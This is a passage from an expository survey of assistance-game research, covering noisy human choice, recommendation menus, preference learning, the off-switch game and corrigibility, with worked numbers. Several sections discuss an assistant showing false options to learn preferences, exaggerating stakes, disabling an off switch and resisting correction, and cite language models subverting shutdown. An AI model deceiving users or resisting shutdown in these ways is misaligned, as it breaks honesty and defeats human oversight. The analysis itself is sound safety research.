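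If errors come from reading effort instead, the size of the gap no longer matters. Suppose that people misread the manual 5% of the time and the summary 1% of the time, whatever the values are. They then average 3.80 with the manual and 3.96 with the summary, a bigger advantage for the summary than in the original example. But this advantage comes from the summary being short, so the assistant could get the same benefit by putting the summary at the top of the manual, as long as the person can stop reading there.

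An experiment could tell the two explanations apart. One group would read "flag 1 is better", another "flag 1 is better by 1" and a third "flag 1 is better by 7". The three messages take about the same effort to read. If the Boltzmann explanation is right, the second group should make by far the most mistakes. If reading effort causes the mistakes, the groups should do equally well.

Suppose the second group does make more mistakes. Whether the assistant should then withhold the numbers still depends on what the noise in the Boltzmann formula represents. The three accounts of it predict the same choices but give the two pages different values at β = 1:

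| What the noise represents | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pure error | 3.862 | 3.928 |
| Unobserved value, averaging zero for each flag | 4.157 | 4.018 |
| Saved effort, with the effort of choosing subtracted | 3.464 | 3.325 |

The summary is better only if the noise is pure error. If the person sometimes has a good reason to run the other flag, knowing that the gap is only 1 helps them decide when that reason outweighs the gap. If choosing carefully takes effort, it makes sense for them to take less care when they know little is at stake. The summary leads them to take as much care over a gap of 1 as over a gap of 4. Emmons and colleagues count the better choices but not the extra effort.

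In the second and third rows, the manual is better at every positive β. The person in those rows is a single rational decision-maker once all the costs and benefits are included, and free information can't make such a person worse off.

Treating the noise as pure error also rewards an assistant for exaggerating. Suppose the assistant knew the true values and always claimed that the better flag was worth 7. A person who believed this would earn 3.996, more than with either honest page. A subtler assistant could open the manual when the gap is 7 and the summary when it is 1. The person would then earn 3.988 if they still thought that the summary could mean either gap, but only 3.862 if they knew the rule and realised that the summary always means a gap of 1.

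In the original example, the person knows that the summary leaves out the size of the gap and is right to expect 4 on average, so the summary doesn't depend on a false belief. But the example shows why an assistant that treats all noise as error has an incentive to make choices seem more important than they are.

### A button that shows everything

In the flag example, the override that Emmons and colleagues suggest could be a button on the summary that opens the manual. In the model, a person with β = 1 expects to earn 3.928 without the manual and 3.862 with it. The difference is so small that they would press the button about 48% of the time and earn 3.896 on average. Adding the button lowers average earnings by only about 0.03 compared with showing the summary alone, even under the assumption that most favours withholding the numbers.

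The button is worth more if that assumption is wrong. People who want to save effort can ignore it when the summary is enough, and those who can use the numbers outside the game, such as to decide whether to recommend the better flag to a colleague, can still get them.

People with a low β often fail to press the button, because they are as unreliable about this choice as about the flags. At β = 0.26, where the manual is better by 0.34, the model predicts that they press it only 52% of the time, so they get roughly half of the benefit. An assistant that suspects it is helping such a person should open the manual for them.

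In the experiment with default baskets, most participants took the basket they were offered, although they could have declined it and uncovered the table as usual. This worked out well because the default was usually a good choice. If the default were poor or a summary were misleading, an override button that few people press would offer little protection, so the designer is still responsible for what appears first.

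In the pure-error case, the assistant leaves out the numbers because it expects the person to choose worse if they know the true stakes. Some people would object to an assistant acting on that judgement even if the person could see the numbers by clicking the button. An assistant that puts the short answer first because it is quicker to read doesn't have to make that judgement.

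## Recommendations used to learn what the person wants

The calculations so far took the assistant's beliefs about θ as given. When the person chooses more than once, the assistant can update those beliefs after each choice.

### What one noisy choice reveals

The assistant updates its belief with Bayes' rule. If the person picks option i from a menu, then

P(θ | i) = P(i | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(i | θ′) × P(θ′).

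The sum runs over every preference parameter θ′ the person might have, and P(i | θ) comes from the model of how the person chooses.

Suppose the viewer's mood lasts all weekend, and the assistant puts the probability of a learning mood at 0.6. On Friday it shows the documentary and the comedy. With β = 0.5, a viewer who wants to learn picks the documentary 95.3% of the time, and one who wants to unwind picks it by mistake 4.7% of the time. If the viewer picks the documentary, the probability of a learning mood rises to

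0.6 × 0.953 / (0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.047) ≈ 0.968.

If the person picks the comedy, the probability that they are in a learning mood falls to 0.069. Each click on the documentary multiplies the odds of a learning mood by about 20, and each click on the comedy divides them by the same amount. A correct click therefore cancels a mistaken one and returns the probability to 0.6.

The assistant learns less from a less reliable viewer. With β = 0.1, a click on the documentary raises the probability only to 0.73. What the assistant learns also depends on the menu. If it adds the travel film, which is worth 7 in either mood, viewers in both moods pick it equally often, so a click on it leaves the probability at 0.6. The assistant also learns nothing from a menu with only the documentary, unless the viewer might switch off.

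### The best menu now and the most informative menu

In the earlier example with two items, A and B, the preferred item is worth 1 and the other 0. If β is 1 and the person prefers A with probability 0.8, showing only A on a single evening has an expected value of 0.8, and showing both has an expected value of 0.731.

Showing both items helps on later evenings because the assistant learns from the person's choice. If the person picks A, the probability that they prefer it rises to 91.6%, and the assistant can then show A alone with more confidence. If they pick B, that probability falls to 59.5%, which is below the 73.1% threshold for removing B, so the assistant should keep showing both. On average, this raises the value of the next evening from 0.8 to 0.849.

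Showing both items therefore loses 0.069 on the first evening and gains 0.049 on the second. If there are only two evenings, the assistant should hide B on both. With a third evening, the gain outweighs the loss, so the assistant should start by showing both. Researchers call this conflict the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

### When one menu serves both purposes

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, show that the conflict between recommending well and learning what the person wants disappears when the person always picks the best item on the menu. They prove that, for such a person, the best recommendation menu of a given size is also the best question of that size. A menu's value as a recommendation is the expected value of the item the person picks from it. Its value as a question is the expected value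 of the single item, from anywhere in the catalogue, that the assistant would recommend after seeing the person's choice.

The proof takes any menu and replaces each item with what the assistant would recommend if the person picked that item. For example, an assistant might ask a viewer to choose between a nature clip and a cartoon clip, each worth at most 5. The choice reveals the viewer's mood, so the assistant can then recommend either a documentary or a comedy to match, worth 10. The proof replaces the two clips with these two films. The new menu is worth 10 immediately, and the viewer's choice from it reveals their mood just as well.

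The same reasoning works for any menu. A person who sees the replacement items can always take the one that the assistant would have recommended after their answer. Recommending the new menu is therefore worth at least as much as asking the person to choose from the old one, so no question can be worth more than the best recommendation menu. Using that best menu as a question is worth at least as much as using it as a recommendation, because the assistant can recommend whatever the person picked.

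Listing the items with the highest expected values usually doesn't produce the best menu. Suppose the catalogue also has a second documentary, worth 9.9 to a viewer who wants to learn and 4 to one who wants to unwind. The two documentaries then have the highest expected values, 7.6 and 7.54, and the comedy has only 6.4. But a menu with both documentaries is worth 7.6, while one with the first documentary and the comedy is worth 10, and the viewer's choice from it also reveals their mood. Variety helps here when the films suit different viewers, which may have little to do with how different the films look.

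The result is weaker when the person makes mistakes. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), a summary by the same authors, covers two kinds of mistake. If the person picks each wrong item with a small constant probability, the result still holds for menus of at most a given size, since the replacement step can produce a shorter menu. Under Boltzmann choice, the best recommendation menu is only a near-optimal question. For menus of up to two items, the replacement argument limits the shortfall to the largest average loss that noise can cause, which is 0.278/β, or 0.56 points for the viewer with β = 0.5. Viappiani and Boutilier report that the bound is small in practice.

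The theorem covers one question followed by one recommendation, so it doesn't rule out a conflict over a longer period. In the example with A and B, hiding B was best for one evening, but showing both was better for learning. If the assistant must recommend a single item after the question, it will recommend A whichever item the person picks, because even after a click on B, A is more likely to be the favourite. As a question, the menu with both items is then worth exactly 0.8, the same as A alone. The gain over three evenings came from being able to show a menu again after a click on B.

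The result also saves a lot of computation, because a good recommendation menu is easier to find than a good question. In one experiment with 506 options, an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best menu. Repeating the replacement step until the menu stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, though this method can produce a menu that isn't the best. A service that shows such menus doesn't need a separate phase of questions, so the viewer can stop whenever they see something they like.

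### Proposals that are hard to evaluate

Viappiani and Boutilier's noise models depend on what the items are worth but not on how hard they are to judge. The models are therefore a poor fit for cases like the sweeping code rewrite described earlier. Zhu and colleagues study such cases as proposal-based sequential assistance (ProSE). The assistant proposes a new version of the work, the person accepts it or keeps the current one, and only the value of the final version counts.

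The person accepts a proposal with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ × g(d)])).

Here ΔV is how much better the proposal is than the current version, d is the distance between them, and g is a function that turns distance into difficulty. The parameter ρ sets how strongly difficulty counts against a proposal. In the earlier notation, κ corresponds to β, and −κρ × g(d) is the bias λ.

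A rejection may therefore mean that the person dislikes the proposal, or that they like it but find it too hard to check. An assistant that ignores ρ will treat every rejection as evidence of dislike. To tell these reasons apart, an assistant can propose something of similar value that is closer to the current version.

The acceptance frontier is the set of proposals for which ΔV = ρ × g(d), so that the person is equally likely to accept or reject. Beyond it, rejection is more likely. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and a value gain equal to the distance. The formula then gives:

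| Distance d | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain in value | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 0.55 | 12.08 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 4.52 |

The last column is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation can reveal about a parameter. For this model it equals

κ² × g(d)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the chance of acceptance. The factor g(d)² is small for nearby proposals, because ρ hardly affects whether the person accepts a tiny change. The factor p(1 − p) is small for very distant proposals, because the person is almost certain to reject them whatever ρ is.

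In this example, the person is most likely to accept a proposal at distance 1, and the expected gain is highest at distance 2, on the frontier. A proposal reveals the most about ρ at a distance of about 3.03, where the chance of acceptance is only 17%.

Proposition 4.1 shows that this pattern is general. It assumes that ρ and κ are positive, that difficulty increases smoothly and without limit as distance grows, and that the value gain grows more slowly than difficulty. Under these assumptions, the proposal that is most informative about ρ always has a chance of acceptance below one half. The peak can't be at a point where acceptance is more likely than rejection, because the frontier lies further out and both factors, p(1 − p) and g(d)², are larger there. The peak can't be on the frontier either, because p(1 − p) is at its maximum there and barely changes with a small step outwards, while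 g(d)² keeps rising.

The proposition covers only information about ρ. An assistant may learn a lot from a proposal about how hard the person finds it to evaluate changes, but little about which changes they want. The location of the peak also depends on ρ, which the assistant doesn't know. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the result to argue that an assistant should plan ahead for what it would learn from each response, not that it should seek out rejections.

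Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, does this by looking two proposals ahead. It keeps a probability for every combination of the person's goal, ρ and κ on a grid. For each possible first proposal, it works out how likely the person is to accept, updates its beliefs once for acceptance and once for rejection, and finds the best second proposal in each case. It then starts with the proposal that has the highest expected final value. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of possible proposals, so the method doesn't scale directly to open-ended work such as writing or programming.

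### Results with simulated users

Zhu and colleagues tested the planner on two small tasks, averaging over 200 random seeds in each condition. They simulated every user with the same acceptance formula the planner uses, so the results show how the planner performs if the formula is right, but not whether real people behave this way.

In the corridor task, versions of the work are points on a tree. A shared corridor of two points leads to four branches of four points each. The simulated user wants to reach the end of one particular branch within five proposals, but the assistant doesn't know which branch. Difficulty is the square of the distance, and in the main comparison ρ is 0.30 and κ is 1.

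Jumping from the start to the end of the right branch would gain 9.5 in value, but the difficulty term is 0.30 × 36 = 10.8, so the user accepts only 21% of the time. If the jump is split into two equal steps, the user accepts the first 69% of the time and the second 96%. An assistant that looks only one proposal ahead kept proposing the full jump for the first four turns, often to the wrong branch, and users accepted fewer than 8% of these proposals.

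The probe task has two possible goals and allows only two proposals. The preferred goal is worth 5 and the other 4. Users accept the preferred goal 95% of the time and the other 88% of the time, so their response to either goal reveals little about which they prefer. If they accept the wrong goal, they won't accept a correction because the preferred goal is then too far away. Each goal also has a probe, an intermediate version halfway to it, which is worth 1 for the preferred goal and −3 for the other. Users accept the right probe 62% of the time and the wrong one only 3% of the time, so even a rejection raises the probability of the opposite goal from 50% to 72%.

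The table shows how often each assistant reached the user's preferred goal, with standard errors of at most about 0.035:

| Assistant | Corridor task | Probe task |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one proposal ahead | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Looks two ahead but doesn't plan for what it would learn | 0.765 | 0.555 |
| PROSE-PLAN | 0.515 | 0.815 |
| Looks two ahead and knows the user's parameters | 0.990 | 0.995 |

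PROSE-PLAN did better than the one-step assistant in both tasks. In the probe task, it started with a probe every time, while the two assistants that did worse never started with one. This supports the claim that planning for what the person's response would reveal can help.

The corridor task doesn't support that claim. The assistant in the second row looks equally far ahead but plans as if its beliefs won't change, though it still updates them after each real response. It reached the goal 76.5% of the time, 25 percentage points more than PROSE-PLAN. Zhu and colleagues, who report this comparison in an appendix, explain that real responses in this task are already informative, so planning for them is partly redundant. Redundancy would explain a tie better than a gap this large. One possible reason for the gap is that neither assistant plans for all five proposals, and the best plan for two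 proposals may be a poor way to start a sequence of five.

The advantage over one-step planning in the corridor also depends on the settings. It disappears when ρ is 0.18, because users can then evaluate distant proposals well enough, and when the shared corridor is itself valuable. In the probe task, the difference in value is much smaller than the difference in success because even the wrong goal is worth 4. The final version was worth 4.73 on average with PROSE-PLAN and 4.53 with the one-step assistant.

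### Showing false options to learn a preference

A probe is a recommendation made to learn what the person wants. It is a real proposal, so the person gets the option if they accept it. Emmons and colleagues, by contrast, describe an assistant that learns a preference by showing an option that doesn't exist.

A person wants to run a job on a computing cluster and can choose between two machines. Each is optimised for either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. It can alter the display so that two CPU machines look like one GPU machine and one CPU machine. It sees which one the person picks, and later it has to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for them.

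To put numbers on this, suppose the right type of machine is worth 10 and the preferred brand is worth 1, with each preference equally likely to go either way. The two machines on offer are both CPU machines, one from each brand, so the first choice can only affect the brand. The assistant has two ways to display them:

- If the display is truthful, the person picks their preferred brand and gets 1. The assistant learns nothing about GPU versus CPU and guesses right half the time, which is worth 5. The total is 6.
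- If the assistant falsely labels one machine as a GPU machine, the person picks by type and gets their preferred brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5. The assistant now knows which type they want and earns 10. The total is 10.5.

The two players could also reach 10.5 with a truthful display if the person picked the machine on the left to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the one on the right to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever the brands. But they would have to agree on this code beforehand, and the person would have to ignore what they want from the machines shown.

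Emmons and colleagues rule out such codes by assuming that the person acts naively, taking whatever gives the highest immediate reward when a choice doesn't affect the later state of the world. According to Proposition 5.2, in some games every optimal policy pair has either a person who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes with observations at both the action and policy levels. At least one optimal pair combines a naive person with an interfering assistant. This remains true if the assistant has no private information, and also if it can send the person messages, because the person has the information that the assistant lacks.

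The problem goes away if the person can send messages too. By Theorem 5.3, if both players can send each other everything they know without penalty, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the person acts naively and takes observations at face value, and the assistant doesn't interfere at either level. In the cluster example, the person says which type they prefer and then picks their favourite brand, for a total of 11.

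The assistant could instead just ask what the person wants. Emmons and colleagues agree that this is reasonable for a single decision, but argue that constant questions would be tiresome when an assistant makes many decisions. Their example supports this only weakly, because one answer about GPUs and CPUs would cover every later job for as long as the preference lasts. With the numbers above, asking is better than the false label whenever the effort of answering is less than 0.5, a twentieth of the value of getting the right type of machine once.

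The example also shows a weakness in the test for deception suggested earlier, which was whether a policy would still work if the person knew about it. Suppose the person knows that the assistant sometimes mislabels machines but can't tell when. If more than a tenth of the displays that show one machine of each type are genuine, picking by type is still their best choice, so the policy still works and passes the test. Yet most people would call the false label a lie. The reward in the game also doesn't include the effects of people discovering that they can't rely on what the cluster shows them.

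### People who are still learning what they like

All the methods above assume the person knows their own preferences. A new user of a video service may not know whether they enjoy documentaries, and their early choices partly reflect what they happened to try first.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this situation. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assisted version, the person suggests an option to a robot in each round, and the robot decides which option to take. Only the person sees the resulting reward. The robot has more power than a recommender because it makes the final choice.

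Helping a person who already knows their preferences is easy in this model. If the person suggests the best option more often than any other, the robot can take whichever option they have suggested most often so far, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. For anyone who has to learn from rewards alone, the loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

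The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose a viewer enjoys 70% of documentaries and knows from experience that they enjoy half of all comedies. They try one documentary and have a 30% chance of disliking it. If they dislike it and always pick what has worked best so far, they will go back to comedies for good. A robot that copies their most frequent choice treats this as a settled preference and never corrects the mistake.

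A better robot has the person try each option again occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise takes the option the person suggests most often. The paper proves that the average loss per round then shrinks to zero, as long as the person suggests the option with the best record to date more often than any other. A recommender could similarly put the documentaries at the top of the screen occasionally, although it can't make the viewer watch them.

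People who learn well alone aren't always the easiest to help. Under a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, a person repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. A person who follows this rule alone never stops returning to poor options. But the robot can infer from each of the person's suggestions whether the last result was good or bad. If those are the only two possible results, the robot can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the total loss under this rule with the robot's help was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. The paper attributes the gap to its approximate training method.

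This advantage depends on the robot being able to overrule the person. The paper also tests versions in which the person's choices always take effect, as they do with a recommender. Win-stay-lose-shift is less attractive in those versions because every switch to a poor option has consequences.

The paper also proves a lower limit on how much the person's choices must reveal before the robot can reliably find the best option. If each of 1,000 films is equally likely to be a viewer's favourite, finding that favourite with 90% reliability takes at least 8 bits of information. One choice from a menu of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, so the robot needs at least three choices, and more if the viewer makes mistakes.

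In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can work out by watching someone learn, if the observer sees the learner's actions but not their rewards. The answer depends on how the learner behaves.

A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find a good action by assuming that whatever the learner did last is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. But the observer can't learn how much the learner values the other actions. A viewer who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy everything equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid errors that grow in proportion to time in such cases.

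The other kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually become accurate. Their mistakes reveal the values of the options they don't prefer. In the film example, a viewer who wants to learn picks the documentary, the travel film and the comedy 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9% of the time. An observer who knows that β is 0.5 can work backwards from these shares:

(1/0.5) × log(78.6/17.5) ≈ 3 and (1/0.5) × log(78.6/3.9) ≈ 6.

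Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows like the square root of time, the observer's total error in estimating the true gaps in value grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. They conjecture a similar bound on how closely the observer can match the learner's eventual choice probabilities.

A person who makes Boltzmann mistakes can therefore reveal more about their preferences than one who quickly settles on a favourite. This matters to a video service when the favourite leaves the catalogue and the assistant has to find the next best film. However, the guarantee is weak for options the person rarely picks, because the error bound is divided by the probability of the rarest choice. The guarantee also requires the observer to know β.

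Neither paper tests its methods on people, and both assume conditions that a recommender may not meet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner eventually finds out what they like. On a video service, this depends partly on the assistant, because a viewer who is never shown documentaries has little chance to discover that they enjoy them.

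## When the assistant should leave the decision to the person

So far, the assistant has had to leave the final step to the person. But many assistants could also act alone. A coding assistant can run a command or ask first, and a video service can start a film or just suggest it. Such an assistant has to decide whether to make a recommendation, which the person may veto, or act without asking.

### The off-switch game

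Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this decision to a single planned action. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The assistant receives the same reward but has only a probability distribution for U. It can do one of three things:

- act immediately, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can allow it (earning U) or switch the assistant off (earning 0).

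"Acting immediately" includes any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the off switch. The person can only stop the action, whereas the person in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game could steer the robot to any goal.

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting for their decision therefore keeps all the benefit of good actions and avoids all the harm of bad ones, so its expected value is at least as high as that of acting or switching off. It is strictly higher if U could be either positive or negative, even if the assistant is 99% sure that the action is good.

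This result requires the person's decision to depend on U. If lightning hit the off switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of U and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

Now suppose that U is +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. Acting earns 0.6 on average, and waiting for a perfectly reliable person earns 0.8. A Boltzmann person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), so waiting earns

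E[U / (1 + exp(−βU))].

At β = 1 this is 0.8 × 0.731 − 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.531, and the assistant should act without asking. At β = 3 it is 0.753, and the assistant should wait. (The paper inverts the parameter, so its β is 0 for a rational person.) Acting and waiting have equal value at β = log 4 ≈ 1.39, where the person decides correctly 80% of the time. The same condition applies to removing an item from a two-item menu.

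The more error the assistant assumes in the person's choices, the less it defers. This holds for any distribution of U, because the value of waiting never falls as β rises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

### How much uncertainty the assistant needs

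If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the decision responds to U. A correction is a decision that overrules the assistant's best guess. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random.

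With β = 1, μ = 1 and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125, so the assistant acts. If σ is 2 instead, it gives 0.562 − 0.352 = 0.210, so the assistant waits. An assistant that is certain of U has σ = 0 and never gains by asking someone who makes mistakes.

In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person got the most value when the assistant's uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the assistant more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of possible actions.

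They also point out that the person's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. If there were other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself.

### Other errors, wrong priors and costly questions

Under Boltzmann choice, the person takes equal care to allow good actions and to block bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. They describe the assistant's situation with five numbers: the probability p that U is positive, its average when positive (u₊) and when negative (u₋), and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case (r₊ and r₋). Waiting then earns

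p × r₊ × u₊ + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × u₋.

(The printed theorem has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but its proof ends with this version.)

In the example with U = ±1, consider a person who allows every good action and catches only 10% of the bad ones. Waiting for their decision gives an expected utility of 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 from acting without asking. A stricter person who catches every bad action but blocks 30% of the good ones gives only 0.56, so the assistant shouldn't ask them. Asking helps only if the share of bad actions the person catches is more than four times the share of good actions they block, because good actions are four times as common as bad ones here.

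Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that their five numbers suffice for any belief and any kind of irrationality. Their formula multiplies an average chance of deciding correctly by an average value, which is exact only if the chance doesn't vary with the size of U among good actions, or among bad ones. A Boltzmann person's chance does vary with U. For example, if U is equally likely to be 1 or 7 and β = 1, the formula gives waiting a value of 3.46, but the true value is 3.86.

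The assistant's prior can be wrong too. If β = 3 and the assistant puts the probability of a good action at 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.8, it will act without asking and get 0.6 on average, instead of the 0.753 it would get by asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the assistant's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Such an assistant obeys a command because the command is evidence about which actions are valuable, so it has no reason to obey if its model wrongly implies that the command carries no such evidence. Carey prefers systems that obey as long as one small, verified component works correctly, but discusses difficulties with simple ways of building them.

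Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examine the assumptions that the game happens only once, that the person is rational and that feedback is free. They find that minor changes to these assumptions can produce an assistant that resists correction. The example with U = ±1 shows how this can happen:

- *Costly feedback.* Asking a perfectly reliable person adds 0.2 to the expected reward. If the interruption costs more than that, the assistant should act.
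- *Repeated play.* Suppose the same action will come up again with the same U. At β = 3, a single approval raises the probability that the action is good from 0.8 to 0.988. This exceeds the person's own reliability of 0.953, so the assistant stops asking.

Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since an assistant that defers imperfectly may still avoid the worst outcomes. A simple calculation gives this some support. If an action is worth 1 with probability 0.999 and −100 otherwise, asking a reliable person adds 0.1 to the expected reward. If the bad outcome were only −1, asking would add 0.001. If each question reduced the assistant's reward, it would therefore drop the trivial questions first, provided that its prior gives the disaster some probability.

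### When the assistant knows things the person doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber and colleagues study a version in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. They find that even a perfectly rational person may then do better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only they know. The assistant writes code that suits one version or the other, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

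| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code it has written. The person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the same replies earn 1.75, the best possible result without communication. An assistant that could tell the person which code it had written would do better by always asking, since the person would refuse both bad combinations and earn 2.

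One might expect the assistant to defer more if the person knew more. Garber and colleagues show that it can defer less. In a second version of the game, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the payoffs are:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits, and the pair earns 1. If the person sees the full number, always waiting earns 7/6, but the best assistant runs code A immediately and asks for approval only for code B, which earns 4/3. The person can then infer from a request that the code is B, and knows enough about the version to use that information.

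Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, as can giving it more possible messages to send or giving the person fewer. If one player knows everything useful that the other knows, or can receive a full report of it, that player can make every decision without losing reward. An assistant that can report everything it has seen can therefore always defer to the person.

Better information never lowers the reward of an optimal pair, but Garber and colleagues argue that how often the assistant defers can still matter, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. They prove that less deference can be optimal in some games, but leave open how often such games arise in practice.

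Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, even if the person ignores the fact that the assistant has asked. With such a person, the extra information can even reduce the reward.

### Learning from stated preferences

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the assistant learns about the person before deciding. The person sends it a list of choices, such as which they prefer of two risottos that differ only in the amount of butter. From these, the assistant estimates a range of possible taste curves. It may then make a new recipe immediately, do nothing and leave the person with the best recipe they already know, or propose the new recipe for approval.

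If a person makes random errors, the assistant will defer to them only if it is uncertain about their utility. This extends the earlier result to assistants that learn preferences from data. If the assistant's model gives only a single best estimate μ > 0 of an action's utility, the expected utility is μ for acting and μ times the chance of approval for asking, so the assistant never asks. To defer at the right times, it needs a distribution over what the person might want.

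Benavoli and colleagues also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing a mistaken person as someone who minimises their own utility. The description is strange, but when there are only two options, choosing the worse one is the same as minimising utility, so the objection affects the interpretation of the formula more than its results.

Some apparent errors may come from the way the assistant asks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who can't rank two options. If the assistant insists on an answer, the person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which makes them look unreliable. Under the off-switch calculation, the assistant then has less reason to defer to them on other matters. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable,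 which the usual methods of collecting preference data for language models don't allow.

The same paper gives shutdown commands lexical priority, meaning that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying one. It cites tests in which language models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Lexical priority would make obedience independent of β. This would protect a person whose judgement the assistant underrates, but it would also require the self-driving car to obey the toddler, so the designer still has to decide whose commands count.

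### When a veto is hard to use

In all these games, the person can reject a proposal without penalty. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) study recommendations that become a default, which the person is penalized for rejecting. In their model, a person chooses between a safe option, such as ordering a medical test, and a risky one, such as skipping it. Skipping the test is the better choice only if the patient is healthy. The person and the algorithm each have some private information, and the algorithm recommends one of the options.

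The loss is c₁ if the person plays safe needlessly and c₂ if they take the risk wrongly. The person loses a further Δ if they reject the recommendation and turn out to be wrong. The algorithm's designer cares only about c₁ and c₂.

Without the extra loss, the person takes the risk if the probability of illness is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). After a recommendation to play safe, this cutoff falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and Δ = 2, it falls from 50% to 25%. The recommendation therefore informs the person and also makes them need stronger evidence to reject it.

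McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why Δ might be positive. One is institutional. A doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice claim, while a needless test attracts little attention. The other is loss aversion. If people judge results against what the recommended option would have brought, and weigh losses λ times as heavily as gains, the extra loss Δ equals (λ − 1) times the ordinary loss.

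As Δ grows, the person follows the recommendation more often and makes less use of what they alone know, so the designer's expected loss rises or stays the same. In some settings, every recommendation policy is worse than giving no advice.

Advice can do harm. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are ill and every mistake has a loss of 1, plus Δ if the doctor went against the algorithm's recommendation to test. The doctor alone is right 80% of the time and the algorithm 60%, with independent errors. If the doctor's own evidence favours skipping the test but the algorithm recommends it, the probability of illness is 27%. With Δ = 0 or Δ = 1, the doctor skips the test. With Δ = 2, the expected loss is 0.27 × 3 ≈ 0.82 for skipping and 0.73 for testing, so the doctor tests. If the same extra loss also applies to going against a recommendation to skip, the doctor always follows the algorithm, and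 the error rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

The same pressure can turn a veto into a formality. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed cost of rejecting advice, whether or not the rejection proves wrong. Adding such a cost to the off-switch example, with β = 3, gives:

| Cost to the person of a veto | Bad actions vetoed | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.753 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.698 |
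| 2 | 4.7% | 0.609 |

The assistant still asks every time, because waiting earns more than the 0.6 from acting. But in the last row it almost always gets its way, so asking for approval is weak evidence that the person is in control.

### Recommending selectively

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm give the distorting recommendation less often, and sometimes give none. In their main example, the person sees a number H and the algorithm a number M, both drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the risky option is wrong when H + M is at least 1. If both kinds of mistake lose 1 and the extra loss applies only after a "safe" recommendation, the expected losses are:

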